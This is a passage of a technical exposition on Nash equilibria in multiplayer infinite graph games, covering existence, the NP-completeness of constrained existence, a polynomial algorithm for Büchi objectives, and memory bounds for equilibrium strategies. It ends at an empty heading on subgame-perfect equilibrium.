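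Ummels repaired the proof by requiring each player's strategy to remain optimal after every history consistent with it. In games without chance moves, uniformly winning strategies for Büchi and co-Büchi objectives have this property because they win from every vertex of the winning region.

Le Roux and Pauly generalise the method to players who distinguish more outcomes than winning and losing. For each player and each play, they consider a two-player game that the player wins by achieving a better result than that play. Under some further conditions, if finite memory is enough to win these two-player games, the original game has an equilibrium in finite-memory strategies. Each player's preferences have to meet the conditions separately, so one player could have only a parity objective while another has a parity objective and must also keep a store of energy from running out.

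## Which equilibria exist and how to find them

Threats of punishment can sustain a play as an equilibrium if the play never enters the winning region of a player who loses it. Every game has such a play, but some players may lose it, so finding an equilibrium in which particular players win is harder.

### Every game has an equilibrium

Suppose every player has a reachability, Büchi or co-Büchi objective, and each player *i* follows a memoryless uniformly winning strategy for the first player in the coalition game for *i*. If the outcome visits a vertex *v* in W_i, then *i* wins. Because *i*'s strategy is memoryless, it continues from *v* as if the play had started there. It is also uniformly winning, so *i* wins the rest of the play whatever the others do, and therefore wins the whole play.

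So the outcome never visits W_i for any player *i* who loses, and threats of punishment make it an equilibrium. For safety objectives, the outcome only has to stay outside W_i until it visits *i*'s forbidden set. It meets this condition because if it visited W_i earlier, *i*'s strategy would keep the rest of the play safe.

The strategies in this proof may not form an equilibrium until we add the threats. In the running arena, W₂ and W₃ contain only *q*, so players 2 and 3 may make any moves. Suppose player 1 moves from *s* to *u*, player 2 moves from *u* to *n* and from *y* to *z*, and player 3 moves from *z* to *p*. Everyone loses, but player 1 could win by moving from *s* to *y* instead. To deter this deviation, player 3 has to threaten to move from *z* to *n*.

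Main uses the same argument for players who want to minimise the cost of reaching their targets, replacing winning strategies with optimal ones. The argument works even in infinite arenas where the coalition has no optimal strategy, because the threats only have to be severe enough to deter deviations.

For finite arenas, Bruyère mentions another way to show that an equilibrium exists. An older theorem guarantees one if the players' costs are bounded and continuous, which means that plays with a long common beginning have nearly the same cost. The number of steps to a target is not bounded, but replacing a cost *c* by 1 − 1/(*c* + 1) and an infinite cost by 1 makes the costs bounded and continuous while keeping their order. The resulting equilibrium is also an equilibrium for players who only care whether they reach their targets, since a player who never reaches the target would lower their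 cost by reaching it at any time.

### Good and bad equilibria

The running arena has equilibria with very different winners.

| Play from *s* | Winners | Why no loser can gain |
|---|---|---|
| *s*, *u*, *x*, *q*, *q*, … | players 2 and 3 | player 1 can only reach *p* through *z*, where player 3 moves to *n* |
| *s*, *y*, *h*, *p*, *p*, … | player 1 | no path leads from *y* to *q* |
| *s*, *y*, *z*, *n*, *n*, … | nobody | player 3 moves to *n* at *z*, and no path leads from *y* to *q* |

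Every play from *s* is an equilibrium outcome except *s*, *y*, *h*, *g*, *h*, *g*, …, which player 1 loses inside W₁. The other plays either end in *p*, where player 1 wins and the token has never visited *q*, or avoid W₁ and end in *q* or *n*.

The equilibrium that ends in *n* is needlessly bad, because players 2 and 3 would prefer the play that ends in *q* and player 1 loses either way. A play is *Pareto optimal* if no other play from the same vertex is better for some player and at least as good for everyone else. The plays that end in *p* or *q* are Pareto optimal because no play visits both targets.

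A finite two-player reachability game always has a Pareto-optimal equilibrium outcome. If both players win some play, neither has a reason to deviate from it. If no such play exists but some target is reachable, an equilibrium that one player wins is enough. To find one, we follow a path to a target until it first enters one of the winning regions W₁ or W₂, and from there both players use their uniformly winning strategies. At least one of them then wins, and the play never visits the loser's winning region.

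*On Relevant Equilibria in Reachability Games* shows that this fails with three players. In its example, the token first moves to a vertex of either player 2 or player 3. Player 2 can either win alone or let players 1 and 3 win instead. Player 3 can either win alone or let players 1 and 2 win instead. Both choose to win alone, so player 1 loses in every equilibrium, even though player 1 wins in both Pareto optimal plays.

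When players care how quickly they reach a target, such a failure can occur with only two players. In another example from the same paper, player 2 moves first and can either reach their own target in 3 steps or pass the token to player 1 in 1 step. Player 1 can then reach a private target in 1 more step or a shared target in 2. Going to the shared target would take 3 steps in total for both players. But player 1 would rather go to the private target, which takes only 2 steps in total, and no later punishment can increase that number. Player 2 therefore goes to their own target first. The token can return to the start from there in 1 step, so player 1 needs at least 6 steps in total to reach a target.

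Conflicts of this kind do not arise in reachability games on a finite arena where every vertex can reach every other, because some play visits all the non-empty target sets. Every player who can win does so on that play and has no reason to deviate.

### Finding an equilibrium in which chosen players win

Alluwaym and colleagues note that every one of these games has an equilibrium, so deciding whether one exists is trivial. *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Infinite Multiplayer Games* argues that applications often need more than an arbitrary equilibrium. The *constrained existence problem* is to decide, given a finite arena, a starting vertex and a set of players, whether there is an equilibrium in which all the players in the set win. The other players may win or lose.

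For reachability, Büchi and co-Büchi objectives, the condition on equilibrium outcomes gives the following procedure.

1. Solve the coalition game for each player *i* to find W_i.
2. Guess which players will lose, choosing only from those who don't have to win.
3. Delete W_i for every player *i* in this guess.
4. Search what remains for a lasso from the starting vertex that all the other players win.

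If the search succeeds, the lasso is an equilibrium outcome. This holds even if a player we expected to lose wins, since winners have no reason to deviate.

Suppose players 2 and 3 have to win in the running arena. We guess that player 1 loses and delete *p*, *g* and *h*. The lasso *s*, *u*, *x*, *q*, *q*, … remains, so the answer is yes. If all three players have to win, we delete nothing, but no lasso visits both *p* and *q*, so the answer is no.

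For safety objectives, the search must record which players have lost, and it keeps the token out of W_i only until player *i* has lost.

*On Relevant Equilibria in Reachability Games* shows that every equilibrium outcome in an n-player reachability game can be replaced by a lasso of length at most (n + 1)·|V| with the same winners, where |V| is the number of vertices. Removing every cycle during which no player reaches a target for the first time preserves the winners and adds no new vertices, so the play still satisfies the condition for an equilibrium outcome. At most |V| steps then pass before the next player reaches a target, and after the last winner has reached one, the play can close a cycle within another |V| steps.

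This puts the problem in NP, the class of problems for which we can verify a "yes" answer in polynomial time given the right certificate. Here the certificate is the lasso, which we can check vertex by vertex after computing the winning regions in polynomial time. Short lassos also exist for the other three objectives, so the same argument works for them.

### Why three of the four versions are hard

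The constrained existence problem is NP-complete for reachability, safety and co-Büchi objectives, so every problem in NP reduces to it in polynomial time. We can prove this hardness by encoding the Boolean satisfiability problem, which is to decide whether some assignment of truth values makes every clause in a list true. An example of a clause is "*a* or not *b*".

**Reachability.** This is a simplified version of the reduction in *On Relevant Equilibria in Reachability Games*. The token passes through one vertex for each variable, where player 0 moves it to a "true" or "false" vertex. Both lead to the next variable. After the last variable, the token reaches a final vertex that has a loop and is player 0's target. Each clause has its own player, who owns no vertices and whose targets are the choices that make the clause true. For the clause "*a* or not *b*", these are "*a* true" and "*b*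 false".

A play corresponds to an assignment, and a clause's player wins exactly when the assignment makes the clause true. All the players can therefore win in an equilibrium if and only if the formula is satisfiable. No threats are needed, because no player can gain by deviating from a play that everyone wins. The hard part is finding a path that visits all the targets, since visiting one may make another unreachable.

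**Safety.** If every player has to win a safety game, the problem is easy, because we only need a lasso that avoids all the forbidden vertices. It becomes hard when some players have to lose early enough. We can modify the reduction by adding one vertex per clause, placed after the last variable. From there, the clause's player can pass the token on or move it to a vertex *d*, whose only edge is a loop. For each clause's player, the forbidden vertices are the final vertex and the choices that make their clause true. Player 0 wants to avoid *d*, and we ask whether player 0 can win in an equilibrium.

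If the assignment makes a clause false, the clause's player has not yet lost when the token reaches their vertex and can stay safe by moving to *d*, which makes player 0 lose. If the clause is true, its player has already lost and gains nothing by moving to *d*. Player 0 can therefore win in an equilibrium if and only if the formula is satisfiable.

For co-Büchi objectives, the search is also easy once the losers are fixed. We need a cycle that is reachable after the deletions and avoids every winner's targets. Choosing the losers is the hard part. To show this, we arrange the clauses of a Boolean formula in a ring. At each clause, player 0 picks one of its literals (a variable or its negation) and moves to a vertex for that literal. The literal's player owns this vertex and can continue to the next clause or move to *d*. Player 0 wants to avoid *d*, and each literal's player wants the token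 to visit the opposite literal only finitely often.

A literal's player can win from any of their own vertices by moving to *d*. So if player 0 wins in an equilibrium, every literal's player who gets to move must also win. The token therefore can't visit both a literal and its negation infinitely often, and the literals it visits infinitely often give an assignment that makes every clause true. Conversely, if the formula is satisfiable, player 0 can always pick literals that are true under one fixed assignment. Any player who loses this play owns no vertex on it and so cannot deviate from it.

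Condurache, Filiot and colleagues (2016) proved in *The Complexity of Rational Synthesis* that the constrained problem for Nash equilibria is NP-complete for reachability and safety objectives, and *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Infinite Multiplayer Games* proved the same for co-Büchi and parity objectives. *On Relevant Equilibria in Reachability Games* shows that the problem is also NP-complete if we require players to reach their targets within given numbers of steps, or require a given number of players to win without specifying which ones. Deciding whether some equilibrium outcome is Pareto optimal is NP-hard and may not be in NP, because checking a lasso then also requires showing that no better play exists. For subgame-perfect equilibria, the constrained problem is PSPACE-complete in reachability and safety games.

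In *rational synthesis*, a designer builds a system, which we can treat as player 0, for an environment whose components have goals of their own. In the cooperative version, the designer proposes strategies for everyone such that the system wins and no component gains by deviating. Since the winning system can't gain by deviating either, this is the constrained existence problem where player 0 must win. In the non-cooperative version, the designer chooses only the system's strategy, which must win in every equilibrium among the components.

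According to *Rational Synthesis* (Bozianu, Filiot and colleagues, 2016), the non-cooperative version is PSPACE-complete for safety and reachability. If the number of players is fixed, the cooperative version takes polynomial time for both objectives. The number of possible sets of losers is then also fixed, and the search for a lasso can record which players have already reached their targets or visited their forbidden vertices.

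### Why Büchi objectives are easier

*The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Infinite Multiplayer Games* shows that the constrained problem can be solved in polynomial time if all objectives are Büchi. Adding vertices to a cycle never hurts a player with a Büchi objective, so we can start with the largest possible cycles and shrink them only when we have to.

A *strongly connected component* is a maximal set of vertices that can all reach each other. A play can visit all the vertices of a component infinitely often if the component contains at least one edge. After solving the coalition games, we can proceed as follows.

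1. Split the arena into strongly connected components and discard those without an edge.
2. For each component C, let L be the set of players with no target vertex in C. They lose every play that stays in C forever.
3. If C contains a vertex of W_i for some *i* in L, delete all such vertices from C. Split the rest into components, and repeat step 2 for each that has an edge.
4. Otherwise, check that every required winner has a target vertex in C, and that some path from the starting vertex to C avoids W_i for all *i* in L. If both are true, answer yes.

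If no component passes the last check, the answer is no.

Apart from single vertices without a loop, the components of the running arena are {*p*}, {*q*}, {*n*} and {*g*, *h*}. All three players lose in {*g*, *h*}, and both its vertices are in W₁, so step 3 deletes the whole component. The other three components correspond to the three kinds of equilibrium outcome in the table.

A "yes" answer is correct because the play can follow the path to C and then visit every vertex of C infinitely often. To see that the algorithm answers "yes" whenever it should, take an equilibrium outcome that the required players win, and let D be the set of vertices the outcome visits infinitely often. D lies inside one of the initial components. A player with no target in that component has none in D, so this player loses, which means the outcome avoids their winning region. Step 3 therefore never deletes a vertex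 of D.

The algorithm eventually reaches a component C that contains D and requires no more deletions. Every player who wins in the outcome has a target in D and hence in C. The outcome enters C and avoids the winning regions of all its losers, including everyone in L, so it provides the path required in step 4. Each round of deletions removes at least one vertex, so the algorithm runs in polynomial time.

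This method doesn't work for co-Büchi objectives, because adding vertices to a cycle can turn winners into losers. It doesn't work for reachability either, because a play may have to visit targets in several components, and it can't return to a component it has left.

### Players who distinguish more than winning and losing

The existence proof requires each player to have a strategy that remains optimal wherever the play goes, and the others to have a suitable threat. Le Roux and Pauly turn this into a theorem with three conditions, for finite arenas in which each player ranks the plays, possibly with ties. For a player *i*, a history h and a play ρ that begins with h, they consider a two-player *threshold game* that starts at the end of h. In this game, *i* tries to extend h to a play that *i* ranks above ρ, and the other players together try to prevent this.

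- One side can win each threshold game, and each side needs only a finite list of finite-memory strategies to win all the threshold games it can win, whatever the history and the threshold.
- For each strategy on these lists, a finite automaton can read the history and determine whether the strategy is optimal from there, in the sense that no other strategy guarantees a better result.
- If a player gains each time they put off the same ending by one more detour, then making detours forever is better than taking the ending at once.

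Under these conditions, the multiplayer game has a Nash equilibrium in which every player uses a finite-memory strategy.

In the construction, each player follows a strategy from the list until the automaton shows that that strategy is no longer optimal, and then switches to one that is. Each switch improves the result the player can guarantee. The third condition ensures that a player who switches forever doesn't end up with a worse result. The resulting strategies are optimal after every history, and their outcome is the intended play. If a player deviates, the others use the automata in the same way to choose a strategy from the coalition's list.

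In a finite arena with the four win-or-lose objectives, each list contains one strategy, which is memoryless and uniformly winning. This strategy is always optimal, so no player has to switch. The third condition holds because a player with only two possible results can't keep improving.

The conditions can fail in a game with a single player who can stay on a loop or leave it at any time. The player prefers to leave as late as possible, but never leaving is the worst result. The game has no equilibrium, because leaving one step later is always better. It violates the third condition, and also the first, since no finite list of strategies is enough to beat every threshold that the player can beat.

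Le Roux and Pauly also prove a partial converse. Suppose a set of rankings contains the reverse of each of its members, and all multiplayer games with these rankings have finite-memory equilibria. Then, in each of these games, every threshold game from the initial vertex has a side that can win it, and the same amount of memory is enough for all thresholds. They leave open what else is needed to guarantee finite-memory equilibria.

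## How much the players must remember

Players who follow an intended play and punish whoever leaves it must remember how far the token has got and who has deviated. The most direct Mealy machine for a lasso has one state for each position on the lasso and one punishing state for each player who might gain by deviating. It advances one position per step while the token follows the lasso. If the token leaves, the machine switches to the deviator's punishing state and stays there.

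Let n be the number of players and N the number of vertices. Most of the states store the lasso, which can have up to (n + 1)·N positions in a reachability game. With three players and a million vertices, this *standard machine* may need about four million states. In an infinite arena, the intended play may never repeat a vertex, so a finite machine may be unable to store it position by position. Le Roux and Pauly's memory bounds are also for finite arenas.

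Main constructs machines for reachability, shortest-path and safety games whose size depends only on the number of players. The moves still depend on the arena, but the number of states doesn't. For Büchi and co-Büchi games, Main proves that no such bound exists. (Main's conference paper of 2024 covers reachability, shortest-path and Büchi games, and an extended version adds the other two.)

### Two reasons for memory

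The following arena is based on one of Main's examples.

| Vertex | Owner | Possible moves |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | player 1 | *b*, *t2* |
| *b* | player 3 | *a*, *c*, *d* |
| *c* | player 4 | *b*, *t1*, *d* |
| *d* | player 1 | *t3*, *t4* |
| *t1* | player 2 | *c* |
| *t2*, *t3*, *t4* | anyone | only a loop |

Each player *i* wants to reach *ti*, and we want an equilibrium from *a* in which players 1 and 2 win. The token can't leave *t2*, so it has to visit *t1* first and then come back. The simplest such play is *a*, *b*, *c*, *t1*, *c*, *b*, *a*, *t2*, *t2*, … .

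The first reason the players need memory is that the token has to pass through *a*, *b* and *c* twice and leave each by a different edge the second time. Player 1, for example, moves from *a* to *b* on the first visit and to *t2* on the second. A player using a memoryless strategy always makes the same move at a given vertex, so memoryless strategies cannot produce this play.

The second reason is that player 1 has to remember whom to punish. If player 3 moves from *b* to *d*, player 1 has to move to *t4*, and if player 4 moves from *c* to *d*, player 1 has to move to *t3*.

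Both reasons arise because we chose the winners in advance. If we accept any equilibrium, whoever wins, then reachability games always have one in memoryless randomised strategies, as Alluwaym and colleagues prove.

The standard machine for this play has ten states, eight for the positions and two for punishing players 3 and 4. Main's method needs only four states.

### Remembering segments instead of positions

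If a play never visits a vertex twice, the players don't need to store their position on it, because the current vertex already determines the next one. We can therefore cut the play into segments that each visit a vertex at most once, apart from a possible cycle at the end. In the example, two segments are enough:

- *a*, *b*, *c*, *t1*
- *t1*, *c*, *b*, *a*, *t2*, *t2*, …

A machine with two states, one per segment, can produce this play.

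Main shows that we can simplify every equilibrium outcome of a reachability game in this way without changing the winners.

1. Cut the play wherever some player reaches a target for the first time.
2. Remove all cycles from each of the resulting pieces.
3. After the last of these first visits, follow the original play until it returns to a vertex already visited in the last segment, and then repeat the cycle forever. If it never returns to one, keep the rest of the original play.

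The new play has the same winners and visits no new vertices, so it is still an equilibrium outcome. The number of segments is at most the number of winners, or one if nobody wins.

We also save memory by not punishing every deviation. In Main's construction, the players "tolerate deviations that do not exit the current segment". Suppose that during the first segment player 3 moves from *b* back to *a* instead of on to *c*. Since *a* is also on this segment, the others do not punish player 3, and player 1 moves to *b* again.

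Player 3 could do this forever, and players 1 and 2 would then never reach their targets. But player 3 would not reach *t3* either, and a Nash equilibrium only requires that the deviator doesn't gain. The intended play visits none of a losing player's targets, so that player never gains by visiting the play's vertices in a different order. If player 3 deviates in this way only once, the play still ends as planned, whereas the standard machine would go on punishing player 3 forever.

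### A machine with four states

The players still have to know whom to punish when the token leaves the current segment. Only the owner of the last vertex on the segment can be responsible, so storing which losing player moved last on it is enough. In the example, players 3 and 4 lose and there are two segments, which gives four states.

When the machine reads a vertex, it updates its state as follows:

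- If the vertex is on the current segment and belongs to a losing player, record that player.
- If the vertex is the end of the current segment, go on to the next segment, if there is one.
- If the vertex is not on the current segment, change nothing.

On the current segment, the players move to the segment's next vertex. Elsewhere, they follow the punishing strategy against the recorded player. The machine can start with either player 3 or player 4 recorded. If it starts with player 3, it does the following on the intended play.

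| Vertex | Recorded player | Segment after reading the vertex | Next vertex |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 3 | 1 | *b* |
| *b* | 3 | 1 | *c* |
| *c* | 4 | 1 | *t1* |
| *t1* | 4 | 2 | *c* |
| *c* | 4 | 2 | *b* |
| *b* | 3 | 2 | *a* |
| *a* | 3 | 2 | *t2* |
| *t2* | 3 | 2 | *t2* |

The rule to change nothing outside the segment matters for longer detours. Suppose, as in another of Main's examples, that the token goes from *b* to *d* through a vertex *e*, which belongs to player 4, before player 1 has to choose whom to punish. If player 3 leaves the second segment by moving to *e*, the machine records player 3 and keeps that record at *e* and *d*, so player 1 punishes player 3 by moving to *t4*. If the machine recorded the owner of *e* instead, player 1 would punish player 4 by moving to *t3*, and player 3 would win.

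The machine doesn't grow with the length of the segments. If we replace the edge from *a* to *b* with a path through a hundred new vertices, the standard machine needs a hundred more states, while this one still has four.

### Why n² states are enough in reachability games

The machine has one state for each combination of a losing player and a segment. If everyone wins, it records an arbitrary player in place of a losing one. There are at most n players to record and at most n segments, so the machine has at most n² states.

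This bound is loose. If w players win, where 0 < w < n, there are at most w segments and n − w losing players, so the machine has at most w·(n − w) states, which is never more than n²/4. If nobody wins or everybody wins, n states are enough.

To prove that the strategies form an equilibrium, take a losing player *i* and let *i* play in any way at all while the others use the machine. The intended play never visits W_i, so it lies entirely in the trap where the coalition can keep *i* away from the target. We show that two things are true at every step:

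- The token is in the trap.
- If the token is not on the current segment, the recorded player is *i*.

Both are true at the start, when the token is on the first segment. We show that the token stays in the trap by considering who moves next.

- If *i* moves, the token stays in the trap because *i* cannot leave it.
- If another player moves from a vertex on the current segment, the next vertex is on the intended play and therefore in the trap.
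- If another player moves from a vertex outside the current segment, the recorded player is *i*. The mover follows the punishing strategy against *i*, which stays in the trap.

The second statement remains true because only *i* can take the token off the current segment. The machine records *i* at the vertex where the token leaves and keeps that record until the token returns to the segment. The token therefore never leaves the trap, which contains no target of *i*, so *i* loses.

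The proof relies on the fact that the second player in a reachability game only has to keep the play in a trap to win. Moves along the intended play and punishing moves both keep it there, so the players can switch between them as often as they like.

### Shortest-path games: returning to the play can be too generous

In a shortest-path game, a player who reaches a target may still gain by reaching it along a shorter path, so the machine must record every player, including those who reach their targets. Even then, the rule for reachability games can fail, as the following version of another example from Main shows.

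| Vertex | Owner | Possible moves |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | player 1 | *b*, *c* |
| *b* | anyone | *d* |
| *c* | player 2 | *d*, *t12* |
| *d* | player 3 | *t*, *e* |
| *t*, *t12*, *e* | anyone | only a loop |

All three players have *t* as a target, and players 1 and 2 also have *t12*. The path from *a* through *b* to *d* costs 4, and every other edge costs 1. The intended play *a*, *b*, *d*, *t*, *t*, … costs each player 5.

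Suppose player 1 moves from *a* to *c* instead. If player 2 then moves to *t12*, player 1's cost is only 2. If player 2 moves to *d*, the token is back on the intended play. Under the rule for reachability games, player 3 would then move to *t*, and player 1's cost would be only 3. To prevent this, player 3 has to remember the deviation and move from *d* to *e*.

Main therefore adds one punishing state for each player. If a player leaves the current segment, the machine enters that player's punishing state and stays there. The coalition then uses a threshold strategy, so the player does no better by deviating than by following the intended play.

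The segments must also have minimum cost, so when we simplify the original outcome, we replace each piece between first visits to targets with a minimum-cost path that uses only vertices of that piece. A player then cannot lower their cost by visiting a segment's vertices in a different order.

When a player leaves the current segment, their cost so far is therefore at least that of the intended play up to that vertex. From there, the threshold strategy ensures that their additional cost is at least the remaining cost of the intended play, just as it does when the others punish every deviation.

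This argument assumes that all players have the same edge weights. The condition for equilibrium outcomes also applies to players with different weights, but then a path with the lowest weight for one player may have a high weight for another.

In a reachability game, the segment that leads to the last target can also contain the rest of the play, but here the two must be separate. Suppose player 1 can move from *a* to a shared target *t12* at cost 3 or to *b* at cost 1. The only edge from *t12* also leads to *b*, where player 2 can move to player 1's private target *t1* at cost 1 or to a vertex whose only edge is a loop. From *t1*, the token returns to *b*. The intended play is *a*, *t12*, *b*, *t1*, *b*, *t1*, …, and player 1's cost is 3.

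If this whole play is one segment, player 1 can move straight from *a* to *b*. Player 2 ignores the deviation and moves to *t1*, so player 1's cost is only 2. If the first segment ends at *t12*, the move to *b* leaves the segment, and player 2 punishes it.

There are thus at most n + 1 segments. The machine needs one state for each of the n players on each segment, plus n permanent punishing states, for a total of at most n·(n + 1) + n = n² + 2n states.

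The bound requires nonnegative weights. In an example by Main, the token can go around a cycle with negative total weight before it reaches player 1's target. For every number k, some equilibrium outcome goes around the cycle k times, gives player 1 a cost of −k and requires k memory states. Therefore, no bound that depends only on the number of players covers all of these outcomes.

### Safety games: the coalition must finish the punishment

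Against a player with a safety objective, the coalition has to make progress towards a forbidden vertex, and returning to the intended play can undo that progress.

In a version of Main's example, player 1 can move from *a* to *b* or *c*, and both lead to *d*. Player 2 can stay at *d* forever or move to *e*, where the only move is a loop back to *e*. Player 1 wants to avoid *b* and *e*, and player 2 wants to avoid *c*. The intended play is *a*, *b*, *d*, *d*, …, which player 2 wins.

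If player 1 moves to *c* instead, player 2 has already lost but can still make player 1 lose by moving from *d* to *e*. Suppose the players treat the whole intended play as one segment and stop punishing when the token returns to it. Player 2 then stays at *d*, because *d* is on the segment, and player 1 wins. To punish player 1, player 2 has to remember that the token came through *c*.

Ending the first segment at *b* would also solve the problem in this arena, because *d* would no longer be on that segment. But this doesn't help if a deviator can return to the segment they left. Suppose player 2 can move from *a* to *x* or *f*, and player 1 can move from *x* to *b* or *c*. The only edge from *c* leads back to *a*, and *b* and *f* have only loops. Player 1 wants to avoid *b* and *f*, player 2 wants to avoid *f*, and the intended play is *a*, *x*, *b*, *b*, … .

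If player 2 forgets the deviation whenever the token returns to *a*, player 1 can keep moving from *x* to *c* and never visit *b* or *f*. If player 2 remembers the deviation, they move from *a* to *f* and player 1 loses. Main therefore uses permanent punishing states in safety games too.

A player may also gain without leaving the segment. Suppose player 2 can move from *a* to *b* or *c*, player 1 can move from *b* to *a* or *c*, and *c* has only a loop. Player 1 wants to avoid *c*, and player 2 wins every play. The play *a*, *b*, *c*, *c*, … is an equilibrium outcome, because player 2 can threaten to move from *a* to *c* if player 1 returns to *a*. But if player 2 ignores deviations on the segment and always moves from *a* to *b*, player 1 can return to *a* each time and win.

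Main avoids this problem by changing the intended play. The new play follows the original outcome until it reaches a vertex with an edge to itself or to a vertex already visited, then takes that edge and repeats the resulting cycle forever. In the example, this gives *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, …, and both players win. In general, the new play visits no forbidden vertices that the original didn't, so every winner still wins and some losers may now win.

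We cut the new play wherever it first visits a player's forbidden set. Up to the last of these visits, no player can stall by taking an edge back to an earlier vertex. A losing player who stays on the segments therefore still visits a forbidden vertex, and the others punish a losing player who leaves. There are at most n + 1 segments and one permanent punishing state per loser, so the machine again has at most n² + 2n states.

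### Büchi and co-Büchi games: a machine with two phases

A player who loses a Büchi game may still visit their target set finitely many times on the intended play. If the other players ignore deviations on a segment that contains such a visit, the losing player can return to the target infinitely often and so win.

For example, let player 2 move from *v* to *w* or *d*, and let player 1 move from *w* to *v* or *t*. Once the token reaches *d* or *t*, it stays there. Player 1 wants to visit *v* infinitely often, and player 2 wants to visit *t* infinitely often. The play *v*, *w*, *t*, *t*, … is an equilibrium outcome if player 2 threatens to move to *d* if the token returns to *v*. If player 2 always moves to *w* instead, player 1 can keep returning the token to *v*, so player 1 wins and player 2 loses.

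Main's machine fixes this by having two phases. We can't make the deviation the new intended play, as we did for safety games, because player 2 would then lose.

1. Up to a point after which no loser's target occurs on the intended play, the machine stores every position and punishes every deviation.
2. After that, it stores only the current segment and the last loser to move, and ignores deviations on the segment.

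In both phases, the machine punishes deviators permanently. In the second phase, a loser who stays on the segments never visits their target again, so they cannot win.

In a finite arena, the first phase takes at most N states, because we can remove all cycles from that part of the play. In the second phase, the play runs through one target vertex for each winner and then starts again, so at most n segments repeat forever. The second phase needs at most n² states and the permanent punishing states add at most n, so the total is at most N + n² + n.

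The bound for the standard machine is (N + 2)·n. It exceeds Main's bound by (n − 1)·(N − n), so with at least two players, Main's bound is lower exactly when there are more vertices than players.

For co-Büchi objectives, the second phase begins when the play no longer visits any vertices that the winners may visit only finitely often. Deviations that stay on the remaining vertices can't harm the winners, but they may still help a loser. If all the current winners and at least one other player win some play on these vertices, we make that play the new intended continuation. Each replacement increases the number of winners, so we eventually reach a play on which no such deviation is profitable.

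In a finite arena, the result is a simple lasso, which visits no vertex twice before it repeats its cycle. The second phase therefore needs only one segment, and the whole machine has at most N + 2n states. The standard machine is smaller here, with at most N + n states, so Main's construction is useful mainly in infinite arenas.

### Some Büchi games require memory that grows with the arena

The previous example is the smallest in a family of two-player games that Main uses to show that no bound can depend on the number of players alone. For each p ≥ 1, the arena has 2p + 2 vertices and the following moves, where v_{p+1} is another name for *t*.

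| Vertex | Owner | Possible moves |
|---|---|---|
| v_q, for q = 1, …, p | player 2 | w_q, *d* |
| w_q, for q = 1, …, p | player 1 | v₁, v₂, …, v_{q+1} |
| *t* | player 2 | *t* |
| *d* | player 2 | *d* |

Player 1 wants the token to visit vertices other than *t* and *d* infinitely often, and player 2 wants it to visit *t* infinitely often. We look for an equilibrium from v₁ that player 2 wins. The token can advance by only one index at a time, so it has to pass through all of w₁, …, w_p before it reaches *t*.

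**p + 1 states are enough.** The intended play is v₁, w₁, v₂, w₂, …, v_p, w_p, *t*, *t*, … . Player 1 needs no memory. Player 2 uses a machine with states 1, …, p + 1, where state q means that v_q is the next v-vertex on the intended play. If the token is at v_q when the machine is in state q, player 2 moves to w_q and the machine goes to state q + 1. If the token is at any other v_r with r ≤ p, player 2 moves to *d*.

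Suppose player 1 moves back from w_q to v_r with r ≤ q. The machine is then in state q + 1, so player 2 moves to *d* and player 1 loses. Player 1 therefore cannot gain by deviating, and player 2 already wins.

**p states are not enough.** Suppose player 2 wins the outcome with a machine that has at most p states. Consider the machine's state at the start and after it first reads each of w₁, …, w_p. It must be in the same state at two of these p + 1 moments.

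Suppose the token is at w_r at the later of these two moments. Between the two moments, it travels along a path that ends at w_r. Player 1 can move from w_r to the first vertex of this path, because that vertex is either v₁ or one that player 1 could move to from an earlier w_q, and every move available from w_q is also available from w_r.

The machine is in the same state as when the token first took this path, so player 2 makes the same moves again, and player 1 can repeat the path forever. The path contains neither *t* nor *d*, because the token cannot reach w_r from either. Player 1 therefore wins by deviating, so the strategies do not form an equilibrium.

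Player 2 thus needs exactly p + 1 states, half the number of vertices. Main's discussion of the example ends with the weaker lower bound p, although the proof also rules out p states. Every play in this arena eventually stays at *t*, stays at *d* or avoids both forever, so we can restate both players' goals as co-Büchi objectives and the same argument works. For two players, Main's upper bounds are N + 6 for Büchi and N + 4 for co-Büchi objectives, so in large arenas they are at most about twice what this example requires.

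### The bounds together, and infinite arenas

The table shows how many states are enough for each player. The standard machine's bounds for the first three objectives follow from the lengths of the simplified plays.

| Objective | Standard machine, finite arena | Main's machine, finite arena | Main's machine, infinite arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | (n + 1)·N + n | n² | n² |
| Shortest path | (n + 1)·N + n | n² + 2n | n² + 2n |
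| Safety | N + n | n² + 2n | n² + 2n |
| Büchi | (N + 2)·n | N + n² + n | finite |
| Co-Büchi | N + n | N + 2n | finite |

The new equilibrium has the same winners as the original for reachability and Büchi objectives, and may have additional winners for safety and co-Büchi objectives. In shortest-path games, no player's cost increases. The standard machine can be the better choice in a small safety game, because n² + 2n is less than N + n only if N is greater than n² + n.

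In an infinite arena, a machine with finitely many states must specify moves at infinitely many vertices, so its description may be infinite. "Finite memory" means only that the players need to distinguish finitely many kinds of history. The first three bounds still hold because they do not depend on the length of the segments. A segment can even be an infinite path that never repeats a vertex.

For Büchi and co-Büchi objectives, each equilibrium outcome can be replaced by one that needs only finite memory, but the first phase of the replacement may be arbitrarily long. For example, if we place the arenas for p = 1, 2, 3, … side by side as one infinite arena, Player 2 can win in a finite-memory equilibrium from the vertex v₁ of each part, but no fixed number of memory states is enough for all these vertices.

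Büchi games on infinite arenas also have outcomes that visit no vertex infinitely often, so the segments of the second phase never repeat. Since a separate state for every segment would require infinitely many states, Main chooses the segments so that no two odd-numbered segments share a vertex, and no two even-numbered ones do. This is possible because the play eventually leaves every vertex for good, so each segment can continue until the play will never return to any vertex of the earlier segments.

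The machine then only stores whether the current segment is odd or even, since this and the current vertex determine the next move. For each losing player, it has two such states and one permanent punishing state, so everything after the first phase takes at most 3n states.

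## Credible threats and equilibria that need no memory

A punishing strategy makes the deviator lose, but it can also make the punisher lose. In the following arena, player 1 wants to reach *c*, and player 2 wants to reach *a* or *c*.

| Vertex | Owner | Possible moves |
|---|---|---|
| *r* | player 1 | *a*, *w* |
| *w* | player 2 | *c*, *d* |
| *a*, *c*, *d* | anyone | only a loop |

Suppose player 1 moves from *r* to *a*, and player 2 threatens to move from *w* to *d*. Player 1 loses at *a* but would also lose after moving to *w*, so these strategies form a Nash equilibrium. But if the token reached *w*, player 2 would win by moving to *c* and lose by moving to *d*, so player 2 has no reason to carry out the threat. If player 1 ignores it and moves to *w*, both players win.

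The threats in the running arena don't have this weakness. Players 2 and 3 punish player 1 at *y* and *z*, and no path leads from there to *q*. These two players lose whatever they do, so punishing player 1 doesn't make them worse off.

### Subgame-perfect equilibrium

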